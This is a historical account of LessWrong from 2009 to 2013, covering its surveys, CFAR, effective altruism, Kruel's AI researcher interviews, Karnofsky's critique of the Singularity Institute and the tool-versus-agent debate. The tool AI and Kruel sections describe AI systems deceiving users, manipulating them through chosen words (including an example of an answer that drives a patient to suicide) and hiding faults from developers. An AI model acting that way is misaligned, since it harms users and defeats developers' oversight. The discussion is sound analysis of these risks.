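HPMOR led some people into AI safety, but nobody has counted them. Alexander estimates that the book had hundreds of thousands of readers, and these stories come from the ones it mattered to. Some of these people might have found the subject anyway.

### What the surveys found

Alexander's first survey, in 2009, drew 166 responses. The later totals, listed in *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024), show that the site grew quickly until 2011 and then more slowly. The surveys were open to anyone and relied on self-reports. Alexander suspected that he was missing people who came to meetups or chat rooms but seldom read the site. He knew some who had organised their lives around the community but had never filled in the survey.

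Those who did fill it in were a narrow group. About 89% were male in each survey from 2011 to 2013, down from 96% in 2009, and the mean age stayed close to 27. In 2012, 85% were white and non-Hispanic, 55% lived in the United States, and 41% were students. Practical computing was the most common profession. Liberals, libertarians and socialists each made up more than a quarter, while only 3% were conservatives. The average self-reported IQ was 139, but only about a third gave a figure. The 378 respondents who took an online IQ test averaged 126.

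Many of those who had not come through HPMOR found LessWrong through blogs. The most important in 2011 was Common Sense Atheism, with 18 referrals. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, had become a prolific writer on LessWrong, and by the end of that year he was running the Singularity Institute.

A minority of readers ranked AI first among the dangers facing humanity. Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of people before 2100. In 2011, 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic and 16.5% chose unfriendly AI. In 2012, AI fell to third with 13.5%, behind engineered pandemics (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). On average, respondents gave humanity a 71% chance of reaching 2100 without any such disaster.

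Committed members worried more about AI than other readers did. One reader analysed 822 responses to the 2011 survey, combining each person's karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community into a single score. People with high scores were more likely to name AI as the greatest danger, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought humanity less likely to survive the century. Yudkowsky's essays may have persuaded them, or people who already feared AI may have been the ones who stayed, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, someone who judged LessWrong by its most active writers would have overestimated how much its readers worried about AI.

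One respondent in 2012 described the site as a "robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". Another called it "one of the few sane places on Earth".

### Scott Alexander's essays

Alexander became the site's most popular writer after Yudkowsky, then left in 2013 to start his own blog, Slate Star Codex. He wrote more about psychology, medicine and everyday argument than about AI, and he was good at naming mistakes that readers had often seen.

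In 2012 he proposed the noncentral fallacy as a candidate for the worst argument in the world. Someone who uses it puts a thing into a category that people feel strongly about, so that they will feel the same about the thing, even though it lacks whatever caused the feeling. Suppose a city wants to put up a statue of Martin Luther King, and an opponent objects that King was a criminal. The word is accurate, since King broke the law, but people dislike criminals because they usually hurt others for selfish reasons, which King did not do. If his supporters reply that he was not a criminal, they will lose a dispute about a word. They should instead ask what is wrong with typical criminals and whether it was true of King.

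Alexander applied this to slogans from both left and right, including "taxation is theft". His test doesn't settle the last of these, because a libertarian can answer that theft is wrong because it takes people's property without their consent, and that taxation does the same. The test does at least move the argument from the word "theft" to consent, where the two sides disagree.

### Meetups, camps and CFAR

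Readers had been meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York since the site's early days, and groups soon formed in many other cities. Among survey respondents, 231 had been to a meetup by 2011 and 466 by 2013, including 159 who went regularly. Members of the New York group began a secular winter solstice celebration with songs and speeches.

In the summer of 2011 the Singularity Institute tried to teach rationality in person, with a one-week "minicamp" and a much longer boot camp in Berkeley. The minicamp's organisers asked participants to rate, from zero to ten, whether they were glad they had come and whether their lives would go significantly differently as a result. The median answers were 10 and 7.5. These scores show that participants enjoyed the camp and expected it to help, but the participants had chosen to spend a week there and were judging themselves as it ended. To find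 out whether the camp made them think better, the organisers would have needed to test them later against similar people who had not attended.

The institute held three more camps in May, June and July 2012. That year Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an independent organisation, to run such workshops. A typical workshop lasted four days and cost \$3,900.

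CFAR taught more habits and fewer theorems than the Sequences did. One technique came from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who had found that people are more likely to carry out an intention if they tie it to a specific cue. For example, "I will exercise more" becomes "When I get home and put down my keys, I will change into my running shoes." By late 2013, 105 respondents to LessWrong's survey had attended a full CFAR workshop.

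### Whether members reasoned better

The surveys contain some evidence on whether LessWrong, a site for training rationality, made people more rational. They tested calibration; a well-calibrated person is right about half the time when 50% sure. In 2011 Alexander asked when Newton published the *Principia*. On average respondents were 34% sure of their answers, and 42% were right, so they were slightly underconfident. In 2012 he asked for the year of Thomas Bayes's birth, to within 20 years. Only 17% of the 118 people who were about 50% sure were right, so this group was very overconfident. Long-standing members did no better than the rest.

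Readers objected in the comments on *2012 Survey Results* that one question proves little, because everybody can make the same mistake on it. Bayes was born in 1701, but his famous essay came out posthumously, when he would have been 62. People who remembered roughly when it appeared, and assumed he wrote it in his thirties, would have placed his birth decades too late. The same objection applies to the good result on Newton, since calibration is a property of many judgements and Alexander had tested only one a year.

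CFAR added five questions from research on biases to the 2012 survey. In one, a larger hospital has about 45 births a day and a smaller one has about 15, and respondents had to say which has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller hospital, because the share of girls varies more from day to day when there are fewer births. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the smaller hospital has about 55 such days a year and the larger about 25. In the original study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 22% of people answered correctly, compared with 84% on LessWrong.

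CFAR also compared the third of respondents with the strongest ties to the site with the third who had the weakest:

| Question | Earlier research | Weakest ties | Strongest ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals: correct | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Jack, Anne and George: correct | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Anchoring: effect of a random number | 0.28 to 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In the second of these puzzles, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people reply that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

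The gaps on the first two puzzles barely shrank when CFAR took test scores such as the SAT into account, so intelligence does not explain much of them. Familiarity might, since the hospital problem is a classic of the literature that Yudkowsky drew on, and committed readers may have recognised it. They may also have tried harder, since the survey had no time limit. One reader checked this by counting blank answers as a sign of low effort. People who solved the puzzle about Anne left 16.7 questions blank on average and the others left 17.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Blank answers are a crude measure of effort, but this result gives little support to the idea that committed readers did better because they tried harder.

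The anchoring question is more revealing than the puzzles because anchoring is hard to avoid even for people who know about it, so knowledge of the literature helps less. Respondents generated a random number up to 999, said whether the tallest redwood was more or less than that many feet high, and then guessed its height. The random number should not have affected the guess, but among American respondents a number 100 higher raised it by 14 feet on average. This was a smaller effect than in earlier studies, but people with strong ties to the site resisted it no better than the others. The most likely explanation is that LessWrong attracted people who were good at such puzzles and taught them to recognise more of them. No survey of this kind could measure whether they also made better decisions in their own lives.

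### LessWrong and effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its early organisations could have started without LessWrong, so The Spectator gives Yudkowsky too much credit when it calls him a key thinker behind both the movement and its founders. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who would criticise the Singularity Institute in 2012, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. They had worked at a hedge fund and could not find out which charities achieved anything with donors' money. In Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009, and its members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Ord and MacAskill were inspired by Peter Singer, who had argued in 1972 that people who can prevent great suffering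 with little sacrifice ought to do so.

The groups overlapped from early on. Ord had written about catastrophic risks with a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, which backed LessWrong. On the site in 2010, Alexander argued for "efficient charity" by comparing a donor to an Arctic explorer on a tight budget. The explorer has to weigh the warmest parka against a sleeping bag, because a bad choice could be fatal. A donor's bad choices can also be fatal, but to other people, so they are easier to miss.

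By 2013, 468 of LessWrong's survey respondents called themselves effective altruists. Around that time, Benjamin Todd, who helped found the Oxford careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were one to two thousand worldwide. Together these figures would put between a quarter and a half of the movement on LessWrong. That is probably too high, since calling oneself an effective altruist in a survey takes less commitment than Todd may have had in mind. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* found 813 members of the movement, but warns that its sample may over-represent some groups and under-represent others.

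LessWrong's more distinctive contribution was to bring concern about AI into effective altruism, whose founders had begun with global poverty. In the 2013 survey, effective altruists reported giving an average of \$2,503 a year to charity, including about \$800 to MIRI or CFAR. Other respondents reported an average of \$523, including \$53 to those two. A few large donors account for most of the giving to MIRI and CFAR, since more than three-quarters of all respondents gave them nothing.

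A critic of the movement claimed that the typical effective altruist on LessWrong gave nothing. Gwern Branwen, a regular on the site, checked this in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*. The median donation was \$100 among effective altruists and \$42.50 among everyone else, which refutes the claim but is still a small sum for a movement about giving. Alexander's explanation was that most of them were young and poor. He had himself written enthusiastically about charity for years before he had a salary, and then began giving away a tenth of it. Branwen's figures partly support his explanation, as donations rose with age and income. Among people of the same age and income, effective altruists gave roughly three times as much as others. The data included hardly any older effective altruists, though, so Branwen could not tell whether the difference would last into middle age, when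 people have the most to give.

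## The case for AI risk meets outside critics, 2011–2013

By 2011 LessWrong's writers had spent two years discussing the dangers of AI, mostly with each other. That year Alexander Kruel, a regular who posted as "XiXiDu", began emailing AI researchers to ask what they thought. *Interview series on risks from AI* reprints his standard message, in which he explained that he was not a journalist and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog.

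### What the researchers said

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees. Twenty of them gave full sets of dates for human-level AI, with median answers of a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Most interviewees thought it implausible that AI would cause human extinction. The sample was far from random, since some researchers declined and others, including Marvin Minsky, never replied. Ten of the 27 people whose dates were precise enough for a later dataset worked on AGI, a field people rarely choose if they expect it to fail.

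Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, was among the friendliest critics. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he called LessWrong's goals "extremely important". He defined human-level AI in his own way, as AI that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do, and gave it a 50% chance by 2050. He thought such a machine had a 90% chance of making itself superhuman within five years, but he put the risk of extinction this century at 0.01%. His figures imply a 45% chance of superhuman machines by 2055, so he must have thought them almost certainly harmless. One reader guessed that he was imagining machines built to fill orders for paperclips, which would have no reason to make as many paperclips as possible.

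Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought the only danger came from AI so stupid that it killed people by accident, and that a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. Pat Hayes, a specialist in knowledge representation, put the risk at zero. He pictured a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scientist with no goal beyond answering questions. A LessWrong commenter replied that a machine whose only goal was to answer a hard question would start by acquiring more computers to work on it.

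Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, took the risk much more seriously and ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that anyone could make AGI safe before knowing how it would work. He also expected the builders of the first human-level AI to scale it up themselves before it began to improve itself.

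In 2011, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He later told TIME that he had settled on the 2028 date years before the 2011 interview. More recently he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By that he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI with the full range of human abilities three to six years later. His 2011 forecast looks very good if "human-level" means an ordinary person's abilities, and a few years early if the term includes the abilities of great scientists and composers.

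Kruel's questions probably put some researchers off. He asked about the danger from "badly done" AI, which he defined as AI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". This definition built the Singularity Institute's idea of safety into the question. Readers warned him that this could make researchers less receptive, and he later replaced "human-level" with ability at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The readers' comments were often harsher than his questions, and one interviewee wrote afterwards, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

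Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, held longer written dialogues with AGI researchers in 2012. One of them, Pei Wang, argued that an AGI would pick up many of its goals from experience, so its education would matter at least as much as the goals it started with. He also thought researchers would have to understand AGI better before they could make it safe.

### Kruel's own doubts

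Kruel was a critic himself. In 2010 he had asked on LessWrong why he should believe the institute's conclusions, which seemed to him to rest on one speculation after another, and why so few experts shared them. His interviews did not convince him. He doubted that a practical AI could work as a pure maximiser of some goal. He also thought that an AI able to take over the world would be harder to make than one that couldn't, so people were unlikely to build one by accident.

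He later mocked the institute's argument by setting it out in steps:

1. Each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean.
2. Future generations will be better still.
3. "Magic happens."
4. The result is software with a superhuman understanding of what people mean that is catastrophically worse than all earlier software at doing it.

Rob Bensinger, who wrote on LessWrong and later worked for MIRI, answered in 2013 that an AI can understand a wish without caring about it, a point Yudkowsky had made with his pebble-sorters. Programmers have to give the AI its goals while it is still too stupid to understand what they want. If they get the goals wrong, it will later understand the mistake and have no reason to correct it. This shows that Kruel's last step is possible but not that it is likely, because programmers who improve an AI gradually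 can reject versions that do the wrong thing, at least until a version learns to hide it.

### Karnofsky's critique

The most influential criticism came in May 2012 from Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend it. Kruel and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, were among those who commented on his draft. Karnofsky considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause, but he thought the institute might be making the risk from AI worse.

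Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built an AGI with goals it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, the cryptographer behind updateless decision theory, who had pointed out that security proofs in cryptography often turn out to be wrong, or to use the wrong definition of security, even after decades of practice. Karnofsky added that the AI might have the right goals but a wrong picture of the world, and that nobody might notice until it had changed the world a great deal. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail if people can't test them and correct their mistakes, and this plan would bet the world on an untested theory.

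Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was very hard, and that an AI could provably keep its goals and, for most goals, still kill everyone. He wanted proofs because he thought an AI that rewrote itself without them was certain to go wrong. But in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but only finitely so. If humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, he would be "pretty relaxed". That is a weak answer to Karnofsky, who objected that the first wrong guess would carry a penalty. But Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90% figure.

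### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. Google Maps considers possible routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. If the driver dislikes it, he or she can change the settings and get another. The program doesn't drive the car, and it gains nothing by misleading anyone. Karnofsky called this kind of software a "tool" and proposed that AGI could work the same way. An agent follows a procedure like this:

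1. Use the data *D* to find the action *A* that scores highest on some measure *P*.
2. Do *A*.

A tool differs only in the second step:

1. Use the data *D* to find the action *A* that scores highest on some measure *P*.
2. Show the user *A*, its expected effects and the other actions that scored well.

The institute had written about "oracles", which it usually imagined as machines with their own goals that people confine and question. Karnofsky's tool had no goals, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. People could use such a tool to study Friendly AI, and could test a proposed set of goals by asking it what an agent with those goals would do.

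He also answered some likely objections. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend how to collect them and let a person decide. If it improved its own code, programmers could make it stop after a set number of rounds. If someone built an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals, that person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought it would be better to work on security measures to prevent such people from launching an agent.

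Yudkowsky thought most of the danger was hidden in the first step of the procedure. No planner can score every possible action. Mathematicians needed about thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, and they did it by inventing new algorithms. A tool that planned better than people would also need to do original research, and its plans would depend on how it searched as well as on its goal. He thought the second step was no easier, because when a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If programmers program the machine to prefer plans that people can understand, it has to predict how people will react to its words, and it can then choose words for their effects.

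He borrowed a reader's example in which a machine follows the tool procedure at every step. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the prediction was accurate and the treatment cost nothing.

Karnofsky answered with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, weights each *n*-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ so that shorter programs count more, and plans for the highest expected reward. Karnofsky suggested computing AIXI's best plan, printing it, questioning the program about the plan's effects, and adjusting the goal until the plan looked safe. People would then carry out the plan by other means.

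Yudkowsky replied that nobody could read the answers. The programs inside AIXI predict what its sensors will show next, but one program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human has thought of. AIXI's goals also concern only its sensor readings, including the reward signal. Nobody knew how to rewrite the mathematics so that AIXI pursued something in the outside world, even in a toy universe. This was his best argument because it applied to the exact procedure Karnofsky had proposed, though it did not show that other kinds of tool would be equally opaque.

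Yudkowsky was less convincing when he defended the institute for never having discussed tool AI. He listed famous AI researchers who had not proposed it either, and pointed out that much software acts without asking, from car stability control to high-frequency trading. This makes the institute's omission understandable, but it had been arguing for years that AGI would be an agent. Muehlhauser, who had read Karnofsky's draft before publication, conceded that the institute had never answered this point in clear writing. In July he added the practical objection that agents are more useful, so if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

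### The discrete jump

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario needed too many things to happen together. He pointed out that computers already beat people in some fields and were steadily beating them in more. He argued that Friendliness theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before these narrower systems had changed the world or helped people prepare. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also noted that programmers judged systems such as Siri by whether they were helpful, so "intelligent" and "Friendly" might be hard to separate. He put the chance at over 90% that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

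Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people liked, and that research could improve the odds. He added that change could come quickly even without an intelligence explosion. If programmers worked out how to write an AGI only after computers had become very powerful, they could copy the first one billions of times. He said the institute's team would study which kinds of research were likely to become obsolete. Muehlhauser's argument was better than the one Karnofsky had attacked, but it was a different argument. Karnofsky replied that an organisation with such a broad mission had to be more impressive, since donors would find it harder to check what it had achieved.

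### The institute's record

Karnofsky doubted that the institute was good enough to carry out any version of its mission. It had few impressive endorsements. Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific arguments, and their speeches made Karnofsky suspect that they disagreed with those arguments. It had passed up chances to test itself by making something outsiders would value, such as a commercial product. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and little on AI.

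He was particularly sceptical of its claims to superior rationality. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he thought writing good essays about rationality didn't prove that someone was rational, just as writing good essays about basketball didn't prove that someone could play it. He wanted evidence such as awards, successful businesses or clear innovations.

Karnofsky also criticized the institute over a 2009 theft of \$118,803, which was 22% of its \$541,080 budget that year. He called the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls and complained that the institute had never properly explained it. He advised donors who cared about extinction risks to put their money in a fund for later use.

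Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He wrote that the institute's leaders, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality and had been "pretty irrational" about running the organisation. He agreed that the institute lacked endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He defended the time spent on LessWrong and HPMOR, saying the institute had needed to attract money and mathematicians before it could form a research team. He said the institute had won court judgments for much of the stolen money and that three or four people now checked the accounts. The board had reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish it for doing so.

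In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the institute and had hoped to find people who could. When a colleague suggested that the recent improvements had needed more money, Muehlhauser disagreed. He said that a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that the institute had lacked "general rationality". This admission was more damaging than anything in Karnofsky's post, because the institute offered to teach rationality.

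### How the dispute has aged

Karnofsky later came much closer to the institute's view of how important the problem was. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a later overview, called it plausible that machines would do many or all human cognitive tasks this century. In September 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about three things: how seriously to take risks from advanced AI, how much to value the effective altruism community, and how to recognise a promising idea. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. It gave MIRI \$500,000 that year, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research.

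The tool AI dispute has a mixed result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress, all of which have kept working: training models on huge amounts of data, rewarding them for good results, giving them more computing time to think, and connecting them to software that lets them act. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to check follows Karnofsky's tool procedure, and one that is allowed to send the email follows the agent procedure. Karnofsky was right that drafting and sending can be separated, but this has given little protection because people wanted agents. In 2023 one commenter on the old debate could still describe AI systems as surprisingly general but "extremely non-agentic". That is no longer true, and on this point Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were right.

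Karnofsky was closer to the truth about how developers would build and study these systems. So far, AI has advanced through a long series of models instead of a single jump. Developers train a model, test it, find faults and train it again, and none has written down a utility function and proved it Friendly. Each generation gives them evidence about the next, and they use existing models to help with safety research, much as Karnofsky had proposed using tools.

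But his argument that a tool would have no reason to deceive still fails. He was thinking of programs whose instructions people had written and could read. Training rewards a model for its results, and if misleading answers score well, training can produce more of them. The question of an AI's goals also remains relevant, though he thought it very probably wouldn't. Companies now employ teams to work on it, but they have made almost no use of the formal theory the institute had in mind.

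### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Muehlhauser had begun his reforms before Karnofsky's post appeared. They included better accounts, monthly progress reports, a public list of research problems and more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He said the reforms had brought the institute to a "basic" level of organisational function.

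The institute then narrowed its work. CFAR took over the rationality training in 2012. In December the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, along with the right to its own name. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 and concentrated on mathematics.

One problem came from Yudkowsky's old question about how an AI could safely rewrite itself. According to a result called Löb's theorem, no consistent system of mathematics that includes arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that accepted only what it could prove would therefore be unable to approve a successor that reasoned exactly as it did. At a workshop in November 2012, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, worked with Yudkowsky and others on a related obstacle, that such a system cannot define truth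 for its own sentences. They replaced truth with probability. For any sentence φ and any fractions *a* and *b*, they required that

$$a<P(\varphi)<b \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1,$$

where the corner marks show that the system is talking about the sentence. If the system gives φ a probability of between 60% and 61%, it is certain that it does so. The group proved that a system like this exists. It knows its own beliefs to any desired precision, though never exactly. But the proof gives no way to compute those beliefs, and the result was still a long way from a safe AI.

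Karnofsky kept asking what the institute's staff were doing. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky told him that Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled the administration and the workshops. Muehlhauser added that Christiano was developing his work on probability further. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up the unsolved problems of Friendly AI, and he thought he might post a first draft on Facebook.

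### The writers leave LessWrong

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky would have written that first draft for LessWrong. But he had finished his last long series for the site early in 2013, and he was now writing mostly HPMOR and Facebook posts. Scott Alexander opened his own blog in February 2013, where he could write freely about politics, a subject LessWrong's users discouraged. Many readers followed him there. Responses to the annual survey fell from 1,636 in 2013 to 1,503 in 2014, their first drop, and nobody ran a survey in 2015. The 2016 survey was addressed to the "diaspora", the community's name for people who had scattered to other blogs and social media.

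Users disagreed about why activity on LessWrong declined. Some blamed harsh comments and the voting system, and in 2014 a moderator banned one user for voting down everything certain people had written. Such behavior may have driven others away, but Yudkowsky and Alexander had already moved elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the site had depended on a few writers who had said most of what they wanted to say there, and that its most active members now had jobs at MIRI, CFAR or the new charities. In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched LessWrong with new software, and it became active again.
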